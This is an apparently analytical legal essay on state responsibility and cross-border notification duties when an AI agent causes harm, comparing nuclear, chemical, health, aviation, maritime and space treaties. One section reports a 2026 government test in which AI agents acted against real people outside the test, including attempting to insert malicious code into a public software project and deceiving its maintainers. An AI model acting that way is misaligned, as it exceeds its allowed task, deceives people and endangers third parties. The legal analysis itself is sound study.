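State C currently has to identify a particular obligation that State A broke through carelessness, and in cyberspace it is disputed whether such an obligation exists. Lawyers usually treat due diligence as part of primary rules, so each obligation has its own standard of care or none. *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2021) argues that due diligence could also be a secondary rule, a general test for when a state is responsible in connection with the conduct of private actors.

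In 1913, the British minister in Mexico passed on a Foreign Office instruction telling consuls how to answer people whose property insurgents had damaged. They were to reply that Britain did not regard a government as liable for damage by insurgents beyond its control unless the government had been negligent and might have prevented the damage. According to Mackenzie-Gray Scott, the International Law Commission treated due diligence as though it could be a secondary rule while drafting its articles on state responsibility, but the final articles contain no such provision.

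Courts developed the attribution tests largely in cases about soldiers, militias and officials, and the tests almost never apply to a company that causes harm by accident. A general rule that made carelessness enough for state responsibility would suit AI in one respect, because a government could no longer avoid responsibility simply by staying out of its laboratories' affairs.

However, even under this rule, a court that held State A responsible for the agent's intrusion would have to identify which of State A's obligations the intrusion broke, because most rules of international law do not bind companies. A single standard of care could also weaken obligations that a state can now breach without being careless. The Commission had a reason to let each primary rule set the degree of fault, since a duty to protect embassies and a duty to pay compensation need not require the same degree.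 The United States also doubts that due diligence binds it in cyberspace, so it would be unlikely to accept due diligence as a condition of responsibility everywhere.

The proposal would change little for notification, because a government's silence is already its own conduct. State C lacks a clear primary rule on when that silence is unlawful. A treaty specifying who must notify whom would help it more than a broader theory of responsibility.

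### The rule for private space companies

States can agree to answer for private conduct, and they have done so for outer space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes a state internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. It also requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted room for companies, so they compromised by allowing companies in on condition that a government answered for them.

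In December 2017 the American communications regulator refused permission for four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, because it feared they would be hard to track. The company launched them from India the next month anyway. Under the ordinary rules on attribution, the United States could have replied that a private firm had acted against its regulator's decision, but Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty still made it answerable for the activity. Lawyers disagree about whether the article makes the company's conduct the state's own in every respect or imposes an unusually strict duty to control companies. On either reading, the government cannot escape responsibility just because the company is private.

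Under a similar rule for AI, State C would not have to prove from abroad what State A's officials had directed or neglected. A government responsible for whatever its laboratories did would also have a reason to find out what they were running, and could then include that information in a notification. Few enough companies build the most capable models for governments to supervise them closely.

The comparison is weaker once the models leave those companies. A rocket launch is a rare, visible event that governments license individually, whereas a model can run in thousands of places at once, and anyone can copy it if its weights are public. It is unclear whether the hospital attack would be the "national activity" of State A, State B or State D. Space law faces a similar problem when an Indian rocket carries an American satellite, but the problem would arise much more often with AI.

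More seriously for notification, automatic responsibility could discourage warnings. If State A had to pay for everything its company's agent did, its lawyers would have a reason to delay notifying State C until they knew how much it might owe. A separate penalty for failing to notify could offset this, but a government may still stay silent if it hopes nobody will trace the attack. Automatic responsibility also raises an objection about liberty, because a government that answers for everything a company does will want a say in all of it. Some people who worry about powerful AI worry just as much about governments controlling it.

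The Outer Space Treaty's duty to authorise and supervise private companies looks easier to adopt for AI than its rule that states are responsible for what those companies do in space. Supervision would give governments the information they need to warn other states, without making them liable each time they issue a warning. States would also have to accept fewer obligations, which matters because few private companies had a stake in space when the treaty was signed in 1967, while AI companies are now among the most valuable in the world.

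### Government contracts and state-owned developers

If State A's defence ministry had hired the company to build the agent, the contract alone would not make the attack attributable to State A. If the ministry had ordered the company to break into the networks of State C's hospitals, the attack clearly would be attributable to State A under Article 8. The case is harder if the ministry ordered a test on its own network and the agent went further than anyone had asked.

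The Commission's commentary on Article 8 addresses the same problem with human agents. A state that gives lawful directions to private people does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. But if the state has effective control of the operation, their conduct can be attributed to it even if they ignored a particular instruction. A court would ask whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. State A would have serious difficulty denying responsibility if ministry staff chose the targets, watched the run and could stop it, but probably not if they only ordered software and waited for delivery.

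The ministry's own choices are attributable to the state in any case, because the ministry is a state organ. Boutin (2022), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state can be responsible before anyone uses a military system if it fails to ensure, during development or procurement, that the system complies with the state's international obligations. Boutin is writing about armed forces but considers many of the arguments relevant to other state uses of AI. A contract is also likely to give the government logs, progress meetings and someone to call. For notification, what the government learns this way may matter more than whether it controls the laboratory.

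A state-owned company is normally a separate legal person, and under the commentary its conduct is not attributable to the state merely because the state founded it or holds its shares. State C would have to show that the company was exercising governmental authority, or that State A was using its ownership to bring about the particular result. The usual defence of this rule is that a state airline or steel mill does business like any other firm, and the same is true of a state-owned laboratory selling access to a chatbot. The rule can still look like a loophole for governments that own many companies.

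The answer changes if the developer is part of the government. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which built the Falcon language models, belongs to a research council of the emirate's government. If domestic law gives such an institute the status of a public organ, Article 4 applies, even though the organ belongs to an emirate rather than the federation.

### The British test of Mythos 5

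In July 2026 a private company's model went wrong while a government body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), was running it. AISI tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), it was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, which was its standard practice at the time.

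In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. UK AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived the project's maintainers. A human maintainer refused the code. UK AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), confirmed that the targets had no part in the evaluation and that the incident caused no real-world harm.

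The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all runs within an hour. Before publishing its report on 4 August, the institute told GitHub, the American platform that hosts the project, and worked with it to tell the users the model had dealt with. The institute also contacted other affected parties. Anthropic knew by 4 August, since Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes a company statement about the incident from that day. The institute's report mentions no notification to another government. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the Cabinet Office did not immediately answer when asked whether anyone had contacted the police.

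Attribution is much easier here than in the hospital case. The Record describes the Cabinet Office as the institute's overseer, while the institute's own web page for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) places the institute within the science department. Either way, the institute is part of the British government, so the decisions to start the runs, open the internet connection and remove the filters were the United Kingdom's conduct under Article 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four intrusions in which Claude models behaved similarly, entering real systems during tests built by a private evaluation partner. No government had run those tests, so no state would ordinarily be responsible for the intrusions as its own acts.

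Britain could reply that it had set the agent a puzzle on a simulated network, and that the agent went outside the task. This defence fails for human officials, because under Article 7 a state is responsible for organs that exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The article does not fit an AI agent exactly, because the agent is neither an organ nor a person. But it would be strange if a government could avoid responsibility by giving a job to software instead of a disobedient officer. In a post on the International Law Blog in March 2026, the legal researcher Marques argues that a state that deploys AI in cyber operations is responsible for consequences it could reasonably have foreseen, whatever anyone intended. The same argument applies to a safety test, even though it is not an attack.

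The evidence on foreseeability is mixed. The institute wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, but it also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. The next government tester will find it harder to argue that such an incident was unforeseeable. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the situation in simulations, Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

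But a wrongful act requires a breach as well as attribution, and a breach is hard to find here. The malicious code was rejected and the institute found no harm, so the incident probably doesn't meet the threshold for a breach of the rules on prevention or due diligence. State officials caused the incident but may not have broken any international obligation, which is the reverse of Albania's position in 1946.

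The same applies to notification. By the time the institute understood what had happened, it had stopped the agents, and perhaps no other country was still in serious danger. If the maintainer had accepted the code, every state whose hospitals or ministries used that software could have been at risk. The United Kingdom, as the operator state, would have known before the United States, the developer state, and without waiting for a company to report. This came closer to happening than the outcome suggests. UK AISI wrote that in several cases only a narrow margin separated failure from success, and that the margin depended on people being alert.

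## How treaties on other hazards choose the notifying state

If the software maintainer had accepted Mythos 5's malicious code in July, no treaty would have settled whether Britain or the United States had to warn the countries that used the software. Treaties on reactors, chemical plants, epidemics, aircraft and satellites do settle in advance which state must notify, but their answers differ. Some give the duty to the state where a dangerous activity takes place or the state whose companies carry it out. Others give it to the state where the harm appears, and one gives it to any state that knows of the danger. None was written for an AI agent in a hospital network, so they apply to States A, B and C only by analogy.

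### Nuclear accidents

Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, and it entered into force a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties, including Euratom and three other international organisations.

Under Article 1 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, a state has a duty to notify when an accident involves its own facilities or activities, or those of "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". The duty arises only if radioactive material has escaped, or is likely to, in a way that could matter for another state's radiological safety. Article 2 requires the state to notify "forthwith" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and every state that is or may be physically affected.

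This wording applies outside a state's own territory. It covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located" and even radioactive power sources on space objects, which are in no state's territory. A state can therefore have a duty to give warning because one of its companies runs a reactor, even if the reactor is abroad.

In the hospital case, running the agent is an activity of a company under State A's jurisdiction, so State A would have to notify State C. State B probably would too, because the data centre is a facility of a company under its jurisdiction. If the data centre belongs to a cloud company with headquarters in another country, that country might also have to notify State C.

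However, the duty under this formula depends on who operates the hazardous facility or activity, and a firm that only designed a reactor has no facility or activity in the accident. If a customer in State D had downloaded the model and run it on its own machines, State D would have the duty to notify, and State A probably would not, although its company built the model.

Article 2 refers to "the State Party" in the singular and has no rule for cases where two states qualify. This has rarely mattered, because a reactor, its operator and its regulator are usually in the same country. Exceptions include Turkey's Akkuyu plant, which Russia's state company Rosatom owns through a subsidiary registered in Turkey. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a separate 1994 treaty, suggests how nuclear regulators might choose. Its preamble reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety rests with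 "the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation". By that logic, State B would be the first choice to notify because it has the machines. But a preamble about safety is weak evidence about who should notify, and a nuclear regulator knows far more about a reactor it has licensed than State B knows about rented servers.

Two warnings about the same accident would do little harm, but it would be worse if States A and B each waited for the other to send one. The 1986 convention reduces this risk by giving every government the same office to call, the IAEA. Once the IAEA receives a notification, it must immediately inform the parties, its member states and any other state that may be physically affected. It also keeps a list of national contact points, which governments must staff around the clock.

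The convention also lets states send a quick warning before they have full details. The first message needs only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The cause, the likely course of the release and the protective measures can follow, and the state has to supply only the information it has at the time. If two states disagree over whether one of them should have notified, either can take the dispute to arbitration or the ICJ after a year, unless a state opted out of this procedure when it joined.

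### Chemical accidents and modified organisms

Governments concluded a treaty on chemical accidents in 1992 under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). UNECE's *Convention on the Transboundary Effects of Industrial Accidents* (2013), the text as amended in 2008, gives the duty to notify to the "Party of origin", meaning any party "under whose jurisdiction an industrial accident occurs" or could occur. Under Article 10, that party must ensure that affected parties are notified without delay when an accident occurs or is imminent.

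In the nuclear convention, a state has jurisdiction over a person or company. In the chemical convention, an accident occurs under a state's jurisdiction, and the definition of an accident refers to an event in an installation or during transport. This much more territorial use of "jurisdiction" suggests that State B, where the machines are, is the party of origin. State A could argue that only typing occurred under its jurisdiction. Because the definition allows for more than one party of origin, State C could reply that an event may occur in two places at once, but that would stretch the text.

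The chemical convention also requires states to prepare for accidents. A party must identify its hazardous activities, using an annex that lists substances and threshold quantities, and tell the neighbours that an accident could affect. If two countries disagree about whether a site could harm one of them, either can ask an inquiry commission for advice. Both countries then draw up emergency plans and try to make them compatible, so a Hungarian town downstream of a Romanian plant can appear in the plans years before a spill.

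State B could not easily do the same for a data centre. An agent with internet access could reach a hospital in any country, so nearly every state would be potentially affected. The servers would also look the same whether they were running a research agent or processing payrolls.

The *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, adopted in 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, covers living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered crops or fish. Article 17 applies when a party "knows of an occurrence under its jurisdiction" that releases an organism which may cross a border unintentionally and do significant harm. As soon as it knows, the party must take appropriate measures to notify the states that are or may be affected, as well as the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online information exchange. It must also consult those states immediately so that they can decide how to respond.

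Under the protocol, a state must give notice only if it knows of an occurrence under its jurisdiction. State B may have jurisdiction over the occurrence, but it has no duty to warn anyone until it notices that something is wrong. State A's government may learn from the company exactly what happened, but it can deny that the occurrence was under its jurisdiction.

Still, modified organisms, like AI models and unlike chemicals, can multiply after they escape. If someone stole a model's weights and ran copies in several countries, or if an agent copied itself onto other machines, the current location of the copies could matter more than the original release. Article 17 addresses only the initial release, through the state where it occurred. It makes no separate provision for a state where the organism has already spread, although that state might be responsible for a new release of its own.

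The EU's version requires notice to more recipients. Under its regulation's chapter on *Unintentional Transboundary Movement of GMOs*, a member state that becomes aware of such a movement under its jurisdiction must inform the public, the European Commission, every other member state and any affected countries outside the EU. A government following this rule has less need to work out who is at risk before it sends the warning. That would help in the hospital case, where State B would not know which countries' hospitals used the scheduling software.

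### Outbreaks of disease

For epidemics, negotiators put the main duty to notify on the country where people fall ill. Article 6 of the World Health Organization's (WHO) *International Health Regulations (2005)* requires each party to assess events "occurring within its territory", using a decision chart in an annex. If an event may constitute a public health emergency of international concern, the party must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Article 7 extends this to unexpected or unusual events on a party's territory "irrespective of origin or source".

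For disease, it makes sense to place the duty to notify on the country where patients are found. Doctors there see the cases first, while the origin of an outbreak can stay unknown for months or years. Until the origin is known, a duty on the country where the outbreak began would be of little use.

In the hospital case, the same rule would put the duty on State C because its hospitals are in trouble, whether the cause is a fault, a criminal or someone else's AI agent. State C can comply within hours because it need not wait for a foreign company to read its logs. But it would be reporting harm it had suffered to an international body, while the governments that could stop the agent would have no duty under Article 6.

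The regulations would not cover the attack. An "event" is a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, and patients could come to harm when a laboratory system fails. But an emergency of international concern must also threaten other states through the international spread of disease, and a broken booking system does not spread disease.

Under Article 9 of the International Health Regulations, a party must tell WHO, "as far as practicable", within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk outside its territory that may cause disease to spread internationally. The evidence must be exported or imported human cases, contaminated goods, or vectors, meaning animals such as mosquitoes that carry an infection. If doctors in one country treat a traveller who caught a dangerous virus in another, the country where the traveller is treated should tell WHO, even though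 the outbreak is elsewhere.

By analogy, State A would have to report once the company's logs reached its officials, and State B once it traced the suspicious traffic. This duty is the closest the health regulations come to providing the warning State C needs. But the two states would warn the international body instead of State C, and the words "as far as practicable" give a reluctant government some room not to report. It is also unclear what would count as an imported case. An agent's commands travelling from State B into a hospital network somewhat resemble a contaminated export, but a model's tendency to attack hospitals, found in a laboratory test before anyone used it, does not.

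If the state where the event is happening does not report it, WHO can still act on information from other sources, such as newspapers or doctors. It asks that state's government to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to acknowledge the request and supply what it knows. No body has a comparable power to question State A about an agent. If one did, an engineer at the company could start the process by calling it.

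Under Article 11, WHO confidentially sends states the information they need to respond. But it generally withholds what a government has notified until certain conditions are met, for example, until it has confirmed international spread or control measures are unlikely to work. This protects a country that notifies WHO from immediate travel and trade restrictions, but other states may have to wait for information that WHO already has.

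The 2024 amendments did not change this allocation. Articles 7 and 9 are not among the amended articles listed in the Dutch government's official text, *Statuut van de Wereldgezondheidsorganisatie* (Officiële Bekendmakingen). The only change to Article 6 was to widen WHO's duty to pass on notifications, which used to cover those in the IAEA's field and now also covers those in the fields of other intergovernmental organisations. India, Malaysia, New Zealand and the United States had proposed naming the UN's food and environment bodies and the World Organisation for Animal Health, according to a WHO compilation (2023). The final text instead refers to intergovernmental organisations in general, which could include an international AI body if states created one with the right competence.

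The United Kingdom accepted the amendments to the International Health Regulations, according to the UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, but the United States rejected them in July 2025.

### Aircraft accidents

Aviation has had to deal with several states at once since its early years. Suppose an airliner designed and built in France, registered in Ireland and leased to an Indian airline crashes in Kenya. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, gives each of these countries a named role. ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024) is the current edition of the annex, from the UN's civil aviation agency, and it defines the roles as follows:

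- The state of occurrence is the one on whose territory the accident or incident happens (Kenya).
- The state of registry is the one on whose register the aircraft is entered (Ireland).
- The state of the operator is the one where the operator has its principal place of business (India).
- The states of design and manufacture have jurisdiction over the organisations responsible for the design and the final assembly (France for both).

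The state of occurrence must notify all the other states involved "with a minimum of delay" and by the quickest suitable means, even if some details are missing. It must also notify the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) if the aircraft is a jet or weighs more than 2,250 kg. The other states must then send the state of occurrence any relevant information they have about the aircraft and crew.

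Under the nuclear convention, the country with the reactor warns the countries downwind. After an aircraft accident, the immediate danger is usually over, so Annex 13 has the country with the wreckage notify the countries with knowledge of the aircraft, in order to find the cause before the same fault brings down another. In 1962 ICAO's assembly urged governments to notify the state of manufacture promptly in suitable cases, and asked them to share any findings that might bear on the airworthiness of that type of aircraft.

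State C's hospitals are the natural counterpart of the crash site, so State C would notify State A, as the state of design and manufacture, and also State D if the operator was a customer there. State A could check whether the same model was behaving badly elsewhere. State C would not have to notify State B, because aviation rules give no special role to the country where the controls are.

Aviation now faces a similar situation. On 26 November 2026 Annex 13 began to apply to certain remotely piloted aircraft, whose pilots sit at a ground station that may be in another country. ICAO extended the definition of the state of manufacture to cover assembly of the pilot station. It did not add the state where the station is located to the states that must be notified, although the station and its recordings count as material for the investigation.

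If the state of occurrence is unaware of a serious incident, the annex requires the state of registry or of the operator to notify it, as well as notifying the states of design and manufacture. A serious incident is a near-accident, which ICAO says differs from an accident "only in the result". For example, an Indian airline might learn from its crew that their plane almost collided with another airliner over Kenya, even though no one on the ground noticed.

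This back-up is a good model for the first hours of an AI incident, when the company may know about an intrusion before the hospitals do. State A or State D would then have to notify State C. But the back-up covers only incidents, not accidents, presumably because a government would notice a crash on its own territory. An AI version would also have to cover harm that has already happened, because governments regularly miss network intrusions, sometimes for months.

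When an accident happens outside any state's territory, or nobody can establish where it happened, the state of registry must investigate and notify the states of the operator, design and manufacture, as well as ICAO if the aircraft is large enough. If the accident happens in a country that has not joined the Chicago Convention and does not intend to investigate, the annex recommends that the state of registry try to investigate or, failing that, the state of the operator, design or manufacture. The state of registry must send the same notifications if it investigates, but the notification rule doesn't specify who must notify if one of the other states investigates instead.

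Annex 13 also makes it easier for a government to share bad news early, because an investigation under it may not apportion blame or liability and must be separate from any court case that does. Gomez and colleagues cite the annex's no-blame investigation of near misses as a precedent for AI. The annex is less binding than a treaty article, though, because a state can depart from one of the annex's standards if it tells ICAO.

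### Pollution at sea

The broadest of these duties, in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), applies regardless of whose ship is leaking or where. Under Article 198, "when a State becomes aware" that pollution has damaged the marine environment or is about to, it must immediately notify the other states it considers likely to be affected and the competent international organisations.

Under this rule, State A would have to warn State C as soon as its officials read the company's report. So would State B if it worked out what the traffic meant, and so would an uninvolved country whose intelligence service was watching the network. State C would have to warn other countries whose hospitals used the same software. States could give these warnings without first settling whose incident it was, which would save time in an emergency.

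The weakness of Article 198 is that it applies only when a state is actually aware of the danger, not when it should have known, and outsiders will find it hard to prove what officials had read and when. Article 204 partly makes up for this by requiring states to monitor the effects of activities they permit. Article 198 also lets a government decide for itself which states are likely to be affected.

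When every informed state has a duty to notify, each may assume that another has already done so. Under Article 216 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the coastal state, the ship's flag state and the state where the ship loaded its waste can each enforce the rules on dumping, but none has to start proceedings if another already has. Article 198, which covers notification, contains no such exception. That is probably right for warnings, since ten identical messages do less harm than a missing one.

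The law of the sea also gives ships' captains a direct role in notification. Article 211 calls for international rules on promptly notifying coastal states that a discharge from a ship may affect. Under the MARPOL convention of 1973, the master of a ship reports a spill to the nearest coastal state, even a foreign one. That state must then relay the report to the ship's flag state and any other state that may be affected. A similar rule for AI would have a company report directly to State C's government, which would pass the report to State A, so that no single foreign ministry could delay the warning.

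### Satellites and their debris

In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, came down over northern Canada, and the UN began to discuss rules for such satellites. While the talks were still going on, two American officials, Sholtis and Rashkow, noted that negotiators had not agreed on a complete set of legal principles but had already approved two on notification of a re-entry.

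The UN General Assembly's *Principles Relevant to the Use of Nuclear Power Sources in Outer Space* followed in 1992. They are not binding, and they cover only nuclear sources that generate electricity on board, not those that propel the spacecraft. Under Principle 5, the launching state must inform the states concerned if a spacecraft carrying such a source malfunctions and radioactive material may fall to earth. It should do so as soon as it knows of the malfunction, and send updates to those states and the UN secretary-general more often as re-entry approaches.

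The 1992 principles give "launching state" more than one meaning. For compensation, they keep the usual definition in space law, which includes a state that launches an object, one that procures the launch and one whose territory or facility is used. For most other purposes, including notification, the launching state is the one that exercises jurisdiction and control over the object at the relevant time. Iavicoli (2003), in *The Concept of Launching State in the NPS Principles*, explains that the definitions differ because a launching state in the usual sense might not be able to exercise such jurisdiction and control.

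If Swarm's four satellites had carried reactors, both the United States and India could have had to pay for damage, but only the United States, whose company operated them, would have had to warn of a re-entry. The drafters made more states responsible for compensating victims than for informing them. An AI agreement could make the same distinction, which might reassure a government that fears a warning will commit it to paying.

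By analogy, State A would have to notify State C because State A's company controlled the agent while it was running. State B would have no duty to warn, much as the owner of a launch site has no duty to track every satellite launched from it. If a customer in State D had taken over running the agent, State D would have to notify State C instead. If the company could still halt the agent while the customer gave it tasks, States A and D would both have some control, but the principles are written for cases where only one state does.

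The 1968 Rescue Agreement, a treaty mainly about astronauts in distress, places the duty to notify on the state where the hazard arrives. A state that learns that a space object has come down on its territory must notify the launching authority and the UN secretary-general. If it has reason to believe the object is dangerous, it may tell the launching authority, which must then immediately take effective steps to remove the danger, under the direction of the state that found the object.

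This arrangement would suit State C. If its technicians found traces of the agent, its government would notify State A, which would have to make the company help clean up the hospital networks on State C's terms. But State C may not know which state to notify. Satellite debris often has markings, and astronomers can match it to an orbit, while an AI agent's commands may be traceable only to a rented server. The Rescue Agreement addresses a similar problem for spacecraft crews. A state that learns a crew is in trouble must make a public announcement if it cannot identify and immediately reach the launching authority.

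### The hospital case under each treaty

The table applies each rule as if it covered AI agents and, where the treaty has an international body, as if a similar body existed for AI. In entries that don't mention State D, the company is assumed to run its own agent.

| Rule | Who notifies | Whom | Gap or duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention, Articles 1 and 2 | A and probably B; D too if a customer set the task | C, other states at risk, the international body | No order between A and B, so each may wait for the other |
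| Industrial Accidents Convention, Article 10 | B | C and other states at risk | B may not know; A has no clear duty |
| Cartagena Protocol, Article 17 | B, once it knows | C, other states at risk, the information exchange | No duty while B is unaware, even if A knows |
| Health Regulations, Article 6 | C | The international body | C doesn't know the cause; A and B may stay silent |
| Health Regulations, Article 9 | A and B, as far as practicable | The international body | C hears only indirectly; only "exported" risks count |
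| Annex 13 | C; A or D if C has not noticed | A and D; C under the back-up rule | B is left out; other possible victims get no warning |
| Law of the Sea Convention, Article 198 | Any state that knows | States it thinks are at risk, international bodies | Many overlapping warnings, or none if no government knows |
| Space nuclear principles, Principle 5 | A; D if the customer controls the agent | C, other states concerned, the UN | B has no duty; unclear if A and D share control |
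| Rescue Agreement, Article 5 | C | A, the UN | C must first find out whose agent it was |

None of these rules would make State A notify anyone merely because its company built the model. If State A has a duty under the nuclear convention or the space principles, it is because the company was running the agent. In aviation, a state that only designed or built the aircraft receives notifications and supplies information, but doesn't start the notification process. A duty to notify based only on being the developer's state would therefore be new, and this matters most for models that other people download and run.

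State C would also have the main duty to notify under three of the rules in the table, which all rely on it being the first to see the patient, the wreckage or the debris. Those rules work because the notifying state has something visible to describe, whereas State C could describe its broken booking systems but not the AI agent that broke them.

### Where the comparisons fail

Aircraft, ships and satellites cross borders, so the law ties each one to a single state through a register. An aircraft cannot validly be on two national registers at once. Even when a French-designed aircraft with an Indian operator crashes in Kenya, there is always one government that can't deny a connection. AI models have no such register, and a customer who modifies a model may produce something its developer no longer recognises. The developer's home state can act as the state of registry while the developer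 runs the model, but not once others have copies. States could create a register, but they would first have to decide which copies and versions to count.

Reactors and chemical plants don't need an international register because they don't move, so investigators can locate a leak. If a data centre is like a plant, State B is the obvious choice to give notice. But an operator can stop an agent in State B and restart it in State F within minutes, and a cloud company may do so automatically. The incident may no longer be happening in State B by the time its officials understand it.

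Distance also matters less for AI. Governments can use forecasts of wind and currents to work out whom to warn first about fallout or an oil spill, and the nuclear convention's list of information includes weather conditions. In the hospital case, however, the countries at risk may be on different continents. The scheduling software's sales records would identify them, but those records belong to a firm that has not yet been involved in the case.

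Tran, using a classification by Louis W. Pauly, puts nuclear accidents among risks of low complexity whose effects unfold over a long time. Attacks on critical infrastructure belong with risks of high complexity that need a fast, coordinated response, and Tran warns that governments in such cases have strong incentives to act alone or opportunistically. A neighbour can also measure radiation without help from the country with the reactor, whereas State C would need help from abroad to trace the agent.

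Finally, a warning about an AI agent can be dangerous. If State A told 100 governments exactly how the agent had entered the hospitals, some of them, or someone who read their email, could do the same before the software was fixed. News of a reactor accident can't be used to cause another one, and the nuclear convention lets recipients use the information freely unless the notifying state gave it in confidence. Security researchers usually handle this risk by telling the software's maker first and publishing the details later. In the hospital case, the maker of the scheduling software might be in yet another country, whose government could press it for an urgent fix. Annex 13 comes nearest to including that country, since it covers the states where an aircraft's engines were made. Under the other treaties, that country would receive a warning only if its own hospitals were at risk.

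## How states warned each other in past emergencies

Naming a notifying state in a treaty helps only if that state's government gives the warning. Past emergencies show what governments did before and after treaties required warnings. No treaty in force clearly required one when a Soviet satellite fell on Canada in 1978, when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 or when SARS appeared in China in 2002. Treaties did require warnings by the time of the Fukushima accident in 2011 and the first COVID-19 cases in 2019.

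### Three emergencies without a clear duty to warn

The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, entered the atmosphere over western Canada on 24 January 1978 and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. According to the Government of Canada's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet Union gave Canada no warning, although it had expected the satellite to come down that day. The Soviet ambassador explained afterwards that parts might have landed near the Aleutian Islands, which belong to the United States. A government that waits until it knows which country will be hit may therefore warn the wrong one or fail to warn any.

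The United States offered Canada help within minutes of the re-entry. It had also told some of its allies about the satellite. A declassified CIA document describes a NATO meeting a week later. The Dutch representative thanked the Americans for their notification, and the Danish representative asked whether the allies would protest to Moscow about the lack of a Soviet warning.

Canada asked the Soviet embassy about the reactor on the first day and repeated its questions several times. It received some information on 21 March and more on 31 May, weeks after the first phase of the search had ended. The search and clean-up cost almost C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million of that and accepted C$3 million in 1981. It complained that the Soviet silence had made the consequences worse, but it based its claim mainly on a treaty that makes a launching state pay for damage regardless of fault.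 The settlement therefore does little to show whether states had a legal duty to warn.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on Saturday 26 April 1986. On Monday, the Soviet leadership discussed what to tell people and agreed on an announcement to the press. The recorded decision includes no message to any foreign government. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) is a translated record of the meeting. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before. Mikhail Gorbachev and several others wanted to publish a statement quickly, and Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, remarked that the Americans would notice anyway. Andrei Gromyko suggested giving special information to friendly countries, since they bought Soviet equipment for their nuclear plants. Gorbachev replied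 that the Soviet public should come first.

By then the cloud was over Sweden. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives the sequence for 28 April:

- At about 10:00 the institute heard that alarms had gone off as workers were leaving the Forsmark nuclear plant. The plant sent non-essential staff away, because at first the leak appeared to be its own.
- At 12:15 the defence research institute learned of the presumed leak and tested an air sample from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances showed that a reactor had had an accident somewhere.
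- At about 13:00 the defence institute reported that the air had come from the western Soviet Union, and listed five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

Sweden did this in three hours because it had a network of sensitive air filters to check compliance with nuclear test bans. But radiation had begun to rise at some of its monitoring stations on 27 April, and nobody collected the readings systematically until the next day. Polish scientists also saw abnormal levels on the 27th but kept quiet for fear of causing mass hysteria, according to Bowdoin College's *Chernobyl in the News April-May 1986*, a course page that relies on *New York Times* reporting. If that is right, Poland, which was in the path of the cloud, also failed to warn other states.

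Soviet officials spent six hours on Monday, 28 April 1986, denying that anything had happened at Chernobyl, Time reported. At 9 p.m., nearly 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement that named the plant and admitted that a reactor was damaged, but didn't mention radiation. The next morning the Soviet leadership heard that the reactor was "practically destroyed", according to the diary extract in Vorotnikov (1986), *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*. An undated document from the National Security Archive shows that the party later approved messages to the leaders of some capitalist and socialist countries. On 21 May, less than four weeks after the explosion, the IAEA's governors set experts to work on a notification treaty, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological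 Protection* (1986).

News of SARS, a severe and often fatal form of pneumonia, took much longer to reach other governments. The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in southern China, on 16 November 2002, according to WHO (2003). China's health ministry told WHO about the outbreak on 11 February 2003, 87 days later. China had no duty to report it, because the health regulations then in force covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The regulations also allowed WHO to use only information that governments supplied (Baker and Fidler, 2006, *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*).

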